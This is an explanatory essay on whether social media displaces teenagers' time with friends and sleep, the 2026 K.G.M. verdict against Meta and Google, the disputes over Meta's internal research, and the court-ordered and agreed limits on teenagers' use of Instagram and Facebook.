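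Researchers also can't separate the effects of age, survey year and generation without further assumptions, because age is the survey year minus the birth year, so any two of these fix the third. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* (Peng and Bauldry, 2025) used 240,576 American time diaries from 2003 to 2022 and narrowed the possible answers by assuming that people spend least time alone at about 35, as earlier research suggests. On that assumption, time alone outside work rose by about 42 minutes a day for women and 25 for men, and the rise probably quickened in the mid-2010s. The evidence of an additional increase for the youngest generations was inconclusive. Even conclusive evidence would only have shown that something changed for people born after a certain year, and smartphones would still be one of several possible causes.

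Twenge and her co-authors also found that teenagers who use social media more see their friends more, even though the average teenager now sees friends less. They argue that social media displaces time with friends across whole groups. Suppose outgoing teenagers used to meet friends five evenings a week and quieter ones three. Everybody joins Instagram and, as a result, meets friends on two fewer evenings a week. The outgoing teenagers use Instagram the most, but they still see friends three evenings a week, while the quieter ones see them only one.

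This is a good argument against treating the individual correlation as a refutation. But it doesn't show that Instagram was the cause, because anything else that kept everyone at home two evenings a week would produce the same pattern.

### Studies that follow individuals

Studies that follow the same people over time mostly find that social media doesn't replace time with friends. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2017), in *Reinforcement or Displacement?*, surveyed a representative sample of Germans twice. People who communicated more on social networks had more face-to-face contact six months later, and their loneliness didn't change.

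The most relevant study of adolescents, *The new social landscape* (Steinsbekk, Bjørklund and colleagues, 2024), followed 812 young people in Trondheim, Norway, with interviews every two years from age 10 to 18. It compared each person with their own average, which removes stable differences between people, such as how outgoing they are. When teenagers liked, commented and posted more than usual for them, they spent slightly more days with friends two years later. The average effect was 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 14. This gain is tiny, but we would expect a loss if social media were replacing time with friends.

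Liking, commenting and posting are the more sociable parts of social media, and someone who watches strangers' videos for three hours may do none of them. Steinsbekk and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using how often the children checked social media and, at 16 and 18, the time their phones logged. The result was slightly stronger. But two years is still a long gap. They mention a few small studies of adults that suggest people have fewer face-to-face interactions on days when they use social media more, and their design couldn't have picked that up.

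Hall and two doctoral students looked at single days by texting 116 adults and college students five times a day for five days to ask what they had been doing in the previous ten minutes. The University of Kansas' *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (2018) reports that people who had used social media earlier in the day were no more likely to be alone later. In a larger survey of adults, the same team found that people who had adopted social media by 2009 had less direct contact with others in 2011. They thought this link was probably spurious because it did not appear in 2009 or 2010. They may be right, but a delayed effect would produce much the same pattern.

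The experiment by Hall, Johnson and Ross comes closest to testing displacement directly. They randomly assigned daily social media users to keep using it as normal or to stay off it for one to four weeks. Every evening, participants divided their 16 waking hours among 19 activities. On days without social media they spent more time browsing the internet, working, cooking and cleaning, looking after children, driving and sleeping. Among the 69 people who switched between using and avoiding social media during the study, work rose from 100 to 132 minutes a day when they avoided it, and browsing rose from 27 to 33. Time with close friends and family didn't increase. Working and housework were also associated with worse moods, so social media had mostly replaced unpleasant or neutral activities.

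The experiment has serious limits as evidence about teenagers. Participants were aged 18 to 68, and few 14-year-olds would spend a free hour on paid work or childcare. Only 135 of the 232 people who took part remained in the final sample, partly because the researchers removed 31 who hadn't stayed off social media, which weakens the random assignment. Some participants also wrote that they had texted, called or met people more, which the diary's broad category for socialising could have missed. Hall and colleagues also concede that the experiment tested the effects of quitting social media rather than joining it.

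Experiments usually reduce screen use and measure what changes. The Danish trial will instead offer children aged 9 to 11 screen-free time with friends, and test whether this increases face-to-face contact and cuts recreational screen use. If it does both, children probably use screens partly because they have too few chances to meet.

### What two extra hours online replace

A time budget shows how these findings can coexist. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), Americans aged 15 to 19 had about 5.7 hours of leisure a day in 2025. They spent 38 minutes of it socialising, 89 minutes watching television, and 92 minutes on games and leisure computer use, which includes social media. Suppose a girl with that average day adds two hours of social media. Even if she gave up all 38 minutes with friends, the other 82 minutes would have to come from elsewhere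 in her day.

| What gives way | Time with friends | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she scrolls on the bus and in front of the television | No change | No change |
| An hour of television and an hour of games | No change | No change |
| An hour of television and an hour of sleep | No change | Down 60 minutes |
| All her other leisure, in proportion | Down 19 minutes, about half | No change |
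| The same, but messages lead to an extra two-hour meeting each week | Down 2 minutes | No change |

In the fourth case, the girl has 248 minutes of leisure apart from games and computers. Two hours is 48% of that, so she loses 48% of her 38 minutes with friends. In the fifth, the extra meeting gives back 17 minutes a day. In general:

change in time with friends = extra meetings that online contact leads to − time online that would otherwise have gone to friends

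An average near zero could mean that both terms are small, or that both are large and cancel out. They could also cancel out across people, if sociable teenagers see friends more often and shy ones see them less. The budget leaves out Twenge's group effect, in which a girl loses time with friends because of the hours her friends spend online.

The situation in the first row of the table is probably common. Pandey cites a Gallup figure of 4.8 hours a day on social media for teenagers, far more than the 92 minutes in the diaries. Some of the gap arises because the diaries record only one main activity at a time, so scrolling during a film counts as television. Some must also come from errors in teenagers' estimates. But phones can also draw attention away from an activity without shortening it, and a diary would still record a dinner at which everyone looks at a phone as a family dinner. *Social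 Media Use and the Quality of Family Relationships*, a study of young people from age 10 to 20, argues that displacement still matters for families because relationships at home depend on how people divide their time and attention.

### Sleep is easier to displace

Seeing a friend requires two people to be free at the same time, but a teenager can stay up late alone, and infinite scroll makes that easy. School still starts at the same hour, so a girl who must get up at 6.30 and falls asleep at 11.15 instead of 10.30 loses 45 minutes of sleep, or nearly four hours over five school nights. Notifications can also interrupt the sleep she does get.

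The Danish researchers consider the evidence that social media displaces sleep firmer than the evidence that it displaces face-to-face contact, which they call inconsistent. The World Happiness Report (2019) notes that teenagers sleep less than earlier generations did and that those who sleep more tend to be happier. But cause and effect are hard to separate here too, since a teenager lying awake worrying may well reach for her phone.

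Common measures of sleep are also poor. The American time diaries count sleeplessness as sleep, including time spent trying to fall asleep. In the experiment by Hall and colleagues, sleep rose when people gave up social media, but the diary covered only waking hours, so the increase probably reflects naps. The IRL Trial in Bradford will combine a night-time block with a one-hour daily limit, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

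I expect a night-time block to protect sleep more reliably than a daily limit protects time with friends, because a teenager with a one-hour limit can still use that hour at midnight.

### Measuring what chatbots replace

Hall and colleagues recommend comparing a medium with the activities it actually replaces, rather than the ones people assume it replaces. For chatbots, that means recording what a teenager would otherwise have done, as well as how long she chatted. Twenty minutes with ChatGPT might replace a web search, a call to a classmate about homework, or a talk with her mother about a break-up, and these are very different losses.

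A companion chatbot is a closer substitute for a friend than a feed is, so it may replace more time with friends if new products mostly replace whatever served the same purpose. Social media users usually have friends on the platform, and a message to one of them can lead to a meeting. A conversation with a chatbot leads to a meeting only if the chatbot encourages the user to contact somebody or helps her work out what to say. Otherwise it adds almost no time with friends to offset the time it takes away. The chatbot is also available whenever the user is, so it can take the place of a friend who would have called back in an hour. Total minutes could easily understate the loss, because confiding in a friend takes little time but matters a great deal to the friendship.

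If a teenager with nobody to talk to would otherwise have spent the evening alone with the television, a chatbot replaces no human contact and may be an improvement. But over time she may have less reason to look for friends, or get less practice at talking to people, and these effects are harder to measure. In the Norwegian study, greater social media use among more socially anxious teenagers predicted a decline in social skills between 12 and 16, although it didn't predict less time with friends. The effect was small and concerned social media rather than chatbots, so it's little more than a reason to check social skills in chatbot studies.

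*Market Definition in the Attention Economy* measured substitution by blocking Instagram or YouTube on people's phones and tracking where the time went, both to other apps and off the phone. A similar trial could block a companion chatbot and add a short diary of conversations with other people, since some experiments on chatbot users already measure socialising. Researchers should also ask participants at the start whom they could call if they were upset. Without that question, a benefit to isolated teenagers could cancel out a loss among those with friends, making it look on average as if the chatbot had replaced nothing.

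## The K.G.M. trial and what Meta's internal research showed

Research on social media mostly reports averages across thousands of teenagers, whereas a personal-injury trial is about whether a product harmed one person. The first such trial over social media addiction took place in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiff was a 20-year-old Californian whom the court identified only by her initials, K.G.M., and her first name, Kaley. Her lawsuit was a test case, one of a few that courts try first so that both sides can estimate what thousands of similar lawsuits are worth.

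### What Kaley blamed, and what the companies blamed

Kaley said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, said she started using Instagram at 9 and that her heaviest use was 16 hours a day, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026). At either age, she was younger than Instagram's minimum of 13. In 2023 she sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google, which owns YouTube. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

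Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, which alter faces in photos. Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she withdrew from friends and family as she used the apps more. She said she constantly compared herself with other people and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Lanier showed the jury a 35-foot collage of selfies Kaley had posted, many of them filtered.

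The jury also saw internal Meta documents. According to one, to win over teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens", and according to another, an 11-year-old was four times as likely to return to Instagram as to a rival app. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Compulsive use is one reason they might. The documents are good evidence of what Meta wanted and knew, but much weaker evidence of what made Kaley ill. To show that, her side relied on her own account and on experts who said the features could cause such harm.

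The companies said Kaley had used the apps to cope with troubles she already had. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The companies also said that no scientific proof links social media to mental illness. Google added that YouTube is a streaming service, closer to television than to social media.

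The therapist's notes carry some weight because they predate the trial, though a therapist who never asked about Instagram would have had nothing to record. The point about coping is less damaging to Kaley's case than it sounds, because an unhappy child can turn to an app for relief and become unhappier as a result. The judge asked the jury to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, which leaves room for other causes, including abuse.

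### The verdict and the appeal

On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed or operated Instagram and YouTube, that this was a substantial factor in harming Kaley, and that both companies had failed to warn users adequately. *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that, at an earlier stage of the case, Kaley's mother testified that she learned of the apps' dangers from a television programme long after her daughter had started using them, and that she would never have given her a phone had she known earlier.

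The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensatory damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million (70%) and YouTube's was $1.8 million (30%). To award punitive damages, the jury also had to find that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud" (quoted in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*). One juror told reporters, "We wanted them to feel it." The jurors weren't unanimous, but California doesn't require unanimity in civil cases.

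Meta and Google asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that in a 26-page ruling she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". A judge reviewing a verdict in this way asks whether the evidence could support it, so her ruling isn't an independent judgment on the science.

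Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said it would appeal too, according to WGAU's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". News outlets had reported no decision on the appeal by early December, and the court could well decide it on a legal question that has little to do with Kaley's health.

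### How design claims get past Section 230

Kaley argued that the products' design features had harmed her. If she had sued over particular videos or photos instead, the companies would almost certainly have won before trial under Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what other people post.

The judge included that distinction in the jury instructions. Jurors couldn't hold a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to Kaley. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) explains that they could hold it liable only for a feature or activity that was part of the platform's design or operation. Taken literally, the instruction largely prevented jurors from basing liability on ranking, the main tool of engagement optimisation. A verdict about infinite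 scroll and autoplay therefore leaves open whether a company is liable for training its software to predict which post will keep a 13-year-old watching.

Meta replies that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Kuhl had already rejected a version of this argument in November 2025, when she sent the case to trial. She held that Section 230 doesn't bar a claim merely because the harm could not have happened without somebody's post. Similarly, a faulty swimming pool drain is still defective even though it's dangerous only when the pool is full.

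Massachusetts's top court went further in April 2026, in the state's separate case against Meta. It was the first state high court to rule on the question, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). The court held unanimously that Section 230 protects a company only when a claim concerns the publishing of information and blames the harm on what that information said. A claim that infinite scroll keeps children on Instagram too long meets the first condition but not the second, because the claim would be the same whatever the posts contained.

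Eric Goldman, a law professor and longtime defender of Section 230, thinks the distinction is "illusory". In *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, he compares a feed to a newspaper, whose editors make publishing decisions when they choose which stories to print, which to put on the front page, and how large to make the headlines. Goldman argues that if plaintiffs can avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company presents a post, they will always do so and the law will protect nobody.

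This argument is more convincing for some harms than for others. If a girl loses sleep because each video starts automatically, her complaint doesn't depend on the content, since cooking videos would keep her awake as well as dieting videos. Body dysmorphia is harder to separate from content. If Kaley came to hate her appearance by comparing herself with other people's photos, the content of those photos mattered. Her lawyers could point to the beauty filters that Meta supplied, but the filters probably didn't cause all the harm.

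The companies also rely on the First Amendment, which protects editorial choices as part of free speech. Kuhl held that endless scroll isn't comparable to a publisher's choice of what to put in a collection, because it affects how people use the platform whatever they are viewing. Calvert collects several objections to treating an app like a cigarette, including the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky's point that novels and television series use cliffhangers to keep people coming back. But an app can also send its users notifications, which a novel can't. One scholar in Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* compares social media to a slot machine that is tailored to its user's favourite games and starts the next round unless she opts out.

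Higher courts haven't settled any of this. The federal judge who oversees the lawsuits against social media companies in northern California ruled that Section 230 protects some features and not others, a ruling the Massachusetts court found unpersuasive. Meta appealed, and in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided only that the appeal had come too early. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026), companies will now have to wait until a case ends to appeal, so they will have to hand over internal documents first. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, welcomes this. The digital rights group EFF objects that small websites will have to pay for years of litigation even when Section 230 would protect them. Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review the Ninth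 Circuit's ruling and, as MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports, a similar one from Nevada.

### What Meta's own researchers found

Meta's internal research has become public in two main waves. The first came in September 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave a large set of company documents to Congress and the press. Harvard's Shorenstein Center counts 19 internal studies of teenagers' health among them.

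The best-known figure, which The Wall Street Journal reported that month, came from a survey in which 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. An internal slide shortened this to "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", which left out that the figure covered only girls who felt bad about their bodies. If 40 in every 100 girls felt that way, for instance, 32% of them would be about 13 girls, not 33. Meta replied that most girls with body image problems had said Instagram helped or made no difference. It also said that on 11 other issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling had found Instagram helpful than harmful.

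Meta was right about the missing condition. But 13 girls in 100 would still be a lot, and a company that finds this has good reason to investigate further. The survey also asked girls what they thought had affected them, and people often misjudge that. This weakness applies equally to the answers Meta preferred.

The second wave came from the federal litigation, when lawyers for school districts filed a brief in November 2025 quoting documents that Meta had been required to hand over. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) notes that the documents weren't public then, so readers had only the passages the plaintiffs' lawyers had chosen. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, complained of "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

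In Project Mercury, the study most discussed in the brief, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people gave up Facebook in 2020. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the plaintiffs, Meta then called off further work and told staff that negative media coverage had tainted the results. One researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies' silence about the harm cigarettes cause. The plaintiffs add that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

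Stone says Meta stopped because the method had failed. People who expect to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better for that reason alone. In remarks that LegalReader quotes, he says that Mercury was a pilot to see whether researchers could get around this problem, and that they couldn't.

That scientific objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the much larger trial by Allcott and colleagues, which Meta helped to run in the same year. That trial also found that people felt slightly better without Facebook. Meta could have published Mercury with the same caveat. The larger trial also counts against the broader accusation that Meta suppressed all evidence of this kind, although its results did not appear until 2025. We can't learn much from either study about Kaley, who blamed Instagram and started using it as a child.

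A second dispute is over how many people have trouble controlling their use. According to the brief, Meta's researchers found "mild" problematic use in 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems in 3.1%. Meta published an upper estimate that 3.1% of American users experienced problematic use. *We're basically pushers* (The Markup, 2026) quotes Previn Warren, one of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, calling this "a lie".

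Calling the 3% figure an "upper bound" was at least misleading, if the brief describes the research correctly, because the phrase suggests that no reasonable definition would give a higher number. Still, a category that includes more than half of all users presumably covers many people who merely wish they spent less time on Facebook. Publishing both figures with their definitions would have let readers decide. Even the smaller figure was hardly reassuring, and according to the brief, Zuckerberg himself remarked that 3% of billions of people is still millions.

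Other documents are messages rather than research. In the most quoted exchange, a Meta researcher wrote that "IG [Instagram] is a drug", and participants went on to call staff "basically pushers". Briefly's *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms* relays a Politico report that the researcher later testified she had been sarcastic. She may have been, but participants also complained of orders from above to make people keep coming back, which fits the ranking targets Meta describes publicly. In a 2016 email about live video, Zuckerberg wrote that telling parents about teenagers' broadcasts would "probably ruin the product from the start". This shows what he thought would put teenagers off, but not whether live video harmed them.

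An internal discussion at Google's YouTube suggested that under-age users' accounts had stayed up for an average of 938 days before anyone detected them. YouTube called the slide with this figure a "cherry-picked view" of its safety work.

Haidt and Rausch have since gathered 31 internal Meta studies on a website, announced in After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*. The collection makes the studies much easier to check. But whistleblowers chose which studies to leak and plaintiffs' lawyers chose which to use, so any reassuring results were less likely to become public.

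### The later test cases ended without a verdict

The next trial was to be over the costs social media imposes on schools. Breathitt County School District, which teaches about 1,600 pupils in rural Kentucky, accused the companies of driving anxiety, depression and self-harm among its students. It wanted more than $60 million, partly for a 15-year mental health programme, and a court order to make the apps less addictive. In February 2026, a federal judge ruled that the case should go to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Cos. Must Face School In 1st Addiction MDL Trial*, 2026). YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled. Meta followed on 21 May, less than four weeks before the trial date (Reuters, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026). About 1,200 other districts have similar claims.

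The next two young plaintiffs the Los Angeles court had chosen for trial either settled or dropped their claims. That left S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who said they had started on YouTube as early as age 3. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with S.J. days before their joint trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, after jury selection had begun. Snap settled with both by 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Meta had also settled with nearly every US state in August.

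A settlement is weak evidence of whether the claim behind it was true. In May, more than 3,300 lawsuits were pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court there. At $6 million each, losing just the state cases would cost about $20 billion, so a company that thought it had a good chance of winning the next trial might still pay to avoid the risk. Settling also kept more executives off the witness stand. The plaintiffs had reason to settle too, because they got money without waiting for an appeals court that might reject design claims altogether.

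Kaley's case is therefore the only one of these personal-injury claims that a jury has decided.

### What the verdict can prove about cause

The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in one person's harm. Jurors who heard weeks of testimony about Kaley's life were in a better position to judge that than anyone working from national surveys. Their finding is compatible with the small average effects in the research, because Kaley was far from an average user.

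But nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared without Instagram. Researchers address this problem by comparing groups, which a jury cannot do. It has to weigh the account of someone with a stake in the outcome against the records a family and a therapist happened to leave. Abuse at home can cause depression on its own, and no test can determine how much of her illness came from abuse and how much from Instagram. Goldman (2026) points out in *Comments on the Jury Verdict* that another jury might have decided the other way.

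Kaley's case also wasn't chosen at random from teenage users. She was one of thousands who sued, and her case wasn't necessarily typical even among theirs. So the verdict doesn't show how many teenagers Instagram has harmed, let alone whether social media caused the rise in mental illness since 2012.

The verdict is also hard to use as engineering advice. The jury considered several features together and didn't measure what each had contributed. The 70% and 30% shares divide responsibility between two companies; they don't mean that Instagram caused 70% of Kaley's symptoms. A randomised test would better show a designer whether to remove autoplay or notifications first.

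### Studying harm when the results can become evidence

AI companies can run such tests on their own chatbots, but Meta's record suggests that deciding what to do about the results is harder. Its researchers looked for harm and found signs of it, but the results were imperfect as well as worrying. An AI company could decide how to respond before it runs a trial. If it were testing a chatbot that messages teenagers unprompted, for example, it could write down beforehand how large an increase in distress or lost sleep would lead it to withdraw the feature. It could also give outside academics the final say over what they publish, as Meta did in the trial by Allcott and colleagues. That would have prevented much of the argument over Project Mercury.

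One objection to doing such research is that Meta would have been safer in court without it. Plaintiffs' lawyers built much of their case from Meta's studies and its employees' messages, and other companies have probably noticed. A chatbot company that doesn't study whether teenagers are becoming dependent on its product will have no damaging findings to hand over in a lawsuit.

Jason Sattizahn, who spent six years at Meta and worked on the safety of its virtual reality products, has testified that the company itself drew this conclusion. In his written answers to a Senate committee, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he says that Meta's lawyers blocked entire studies because it would be "risky" for the company to have the data, and told researchers to collect less incriminating information. He also says that after Haugen's disclosures in 2021, lawyers reviewed almost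 every report he published and edited the results. Meta denies that its lawyers edit results and says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replies that he and his fellow whistleblowers did many of those studies themselves, under these restrictions. The number of studies can't settle the dispute, because his complaint is about which questions the lawyers allowed.

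The law does offer some protection against wilful ignorance. A company can be negligent for missing a danger that a reasonable company would have found, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) argues that failing to consider and disclose a product's harms may expose a company to massive liability. Ignorance can also weaken a company's defence in court. Meta and Google told the jury that science hadn't proved social media harmful, and their defence would have been much stronger if good experiments on teenagers had shown no harm.

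But companies still have an incentive not to study whether their products harm young users. Half of Kaley's $6 million award was punitive, and Kuhl upheld that half because the evidence showed "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of young users, as quoted in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). Conscious disregard is very hard to prove against a company with no records of what it knew. Without Meta's documents, Kaley might have won only the $3 million in compensatory damages, or lost the case.

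Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to study the effects of products that many teenagers use, so that having no data would break the law. They could also protect companies that act on what they find. American courts already stop plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. Internal research has no comparable general protection. A narrow protection for research might stop plaintiffs from using a study to win punitive damages if the company had published it promptly and changed the product, but still let them use it to show that the product caused harm. It should not cover a company that found a problem and kept the feature.

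## Changes to Instagram and Facebook ordered or agreed in 2026

The jury in Kaley's case could award her money but couldn't order changes to Instagram, whereas two cases that states brought against Meta led to changes in both Instagram and Facebook. On 6 August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered changes after a trial, and on 26 August Meta agreed to a longer list in a settlement with most other states. The settlement is a consent judgment, which a court enters as its own order and can enforce. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that Meta therefore can't drop the changes whenever it likes, as it could if they were only company policy.

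The states had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled families about the risks, and illegally collected data from children under 13 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). A trial of four states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August and was due to last through October (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta settled after eight days, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The company denied them and admitted no wrongdoing.

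The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made its own deal for about $1 billion. Florida is still suing, and its attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts" (quoted in Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). The changes apply to users under 18 in the participating states and territories. The judgment took effect on 27 August, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the new feed option, and until late February 2027 for most of the rest.

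### What Meta must change for users under 18

The time limit is two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined. If Meta detects that a teenager has several accounts, it will add up the time on all of them. *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls this a "hard cap", but a parent can lift it. The limit targets heavy use and the displacement that may come with it. It is less suited to compulsive use, which can take far less than two hours a day.

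Teenagers won't be able to post or look at their feed, Stories or Reels between midnight and 6 am unless a parent allows it. This should protect some sleep, though not much. A teenager who scrolls until midnight and gets up at 6.30 can get at most six and a half hours of sleep, and doctors recommend at least eight for teenagers.

Meta must also mute notifications by default from 10 pm to 7 am and, during the school year, from 8 am to 3 pm. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and from the night-time and school restrictions, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family (Meta, 2026). That is a sensible reason, but teenagers probably find messages from friends harder to ignore than any other notifications.

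Pauses will interrupt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when their total for the day reaches 60 and 90 minutes. According to Alabama's summary, the pauses are meant to interrupt endless scrolling, and they partly restore the stopping points that infinite scroll removed. But Alabama describes them as "mandatory pauses", whereas Meta describes "prompts" that "encourage intentional use". They may work less well if the finished product is closer to Meta's description, because a teenager can dismiss a prompt in a second.

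Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised, and Meta must remind them of that option from time to time. This is the only duty that directly concerns engagement optimisation. A feed that doesn't use a girl's past behaviour won't show her more dieting videos because she lingered on one. Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay. The personalised feed and autoplay stay on unless a teenager or parent changes them.

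To reduce comparison with peers, Meta must also hide the number of likes and reactions on posts, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup. California describes the first duty as a ban on showing likes to under-18s, while Meta says it will hide them "by default". Meta already blocked the surgery filters for teenagers, and several other duties also require it to continue existing practices, such as making teenagers' accounts private by default. A more demanding duty is to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

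These changes depend on knowing who is under 18. The judgment sets maximum error rates for Meta's age assurance, which means any method of estimating or checking a user's age. Suppose a service has 10 million teenage users and 100 million adults, and its software wrongly classifies 5% of each group. Half a million teenagers then get the adult version, and 5 million adults get the teenage version until they prove their age. Adjusting the software to miss fewer teenagers tends to restrict even more adults. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, criticises the settlement for neglecting this trade-off. Meta would prefer app stores to verify users' ages and pass them on, which would also move much of the cost and the blame to Apple and Google.

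An independent auditor will test whether Meta complies and report to the states every year for five years. The auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Most of the duties last ten years, so the last five years will not be audited unless the states arrange it separately.

Audits can show whether Meta mutes notifications on time, but not whether teenagers become less anxious as a result. The settlement therefore also sets up an independent research foundation, to which Meta will supply data from users who consent. The technology newsletter Platformer notes that Meta sharply cut back its internal research and data sharing after Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021, and that nobody yet knows how much freedom the foundation's researchers will have. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director whose criticism Bansal and Hendrix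 report, objects that the public won't see the data, and wants independent measurement of harm. The foundation could at least use Meta's records of how long teenagers spend on its apps instead of their own unreliable estimates, although those who agree to share their data may not be typical.

### One teenager's day under each phase

The duties above belong to the first of the settlement's two phases. The second phase begins only if Meta's rivals accept similar terms, and it changes the time limit from two hours across both apps to one hour on each.

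Suppose a 15-year-old spends 70 minutes on Instagram, 40 minutes on Facebook, 30 minutes messaging friends and 25 minutes watching one long video on one of the two apps, for a total of 165 minutes. The 30 minutes of messaging don't count in either phase. The 25 minutes of video probably do, because Meta's announcement mentions no exemption for long videos. The last row of the table shows how much difference such an exemption would make.

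| The 25-minute video | First phase: 120 minutes across both apps | Second phase: 60 minutes on each app |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, watched on Instagram | 135 minutes, 15 over | Instagram 95, 35 over; Facebook 40, 20 left |
| Counts, watched on Facebook | 135 minutes, 15 over | Instagram 70, 10 over; Facebook 65, 5 over |
| Doesn't count | 110 minutes, 10 left | Instagram 70, 10 over; Facebook 40, 20 left |

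The second phase is stricter only for some teenagers. One who divides her time evenly between the two apps can still use them for two hours a day in total, while one who uses only Instagram will have half as much time as before. The bigger change may be at night, when the block will run from 10 pm to 7 am. The girl who gets up at 6.30 could then sleep for eight and a half hours.

### Why the second phase depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap

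Meta will pay about $12.7 billion over ten years, including Texas's share. It will pay another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age assurance, and each pay the states a matching amount. Half of the $5.3 billion depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. Meta's announcement names only these two companies, but Alabama's summary and OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) also list Snap as a company that must agree.

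If the rivals join, the time limit and the night-time block will last for ten years. Otherwise, Meta can remove both after five years, even though it will still be paying the states.

Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. It would like its competitors to face the same restrictions, but evidence supports its argument. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. They were adults who gave up the app completely, but a 15-year-old who reaches her Instagram limit at 8 pm can also switch to other apps on her phone.

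The payments also give the states a reason to bring the rivals in. If YouTube and TikTok each matched Meta's $5.3 billion, the states would collect roughly $16 billion more. Keller, a legal scholar who studies platform regulation, describes the arrangement as a company paying officials "a bounty" to impose rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. The arrangement could make teenagers safer if it works, but it also gives attorneys general a financial interest in rules that Meta helped to write, whether or not those rules are the most useful.

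Two days after the settlement, YouTube, TikTok and Snap hadn't said whether they would agree (Swift, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success*). A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama alone. It will pay $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too. TikTok copied some of Meta's wording, but Keller considers its product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison. An industry standard could therefore be looser than the one Meta accepted if other states prefer TikTok's money now to stricter terms later.

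### Rules that legislators might not be able to pass

Some critics object to how the states got these changes, whatever their effect on teenagers. The First Amendment limits what a government can make a company publish or withhold, but a company can agree to restrictions that a court would strike down in a statute. Lawfare calls the settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials pressured a platform to restrict speech they couldn't restrict themselves. Keller adds that teenagers and other users had no chance to challenge an agreement that affects what they can read and say.

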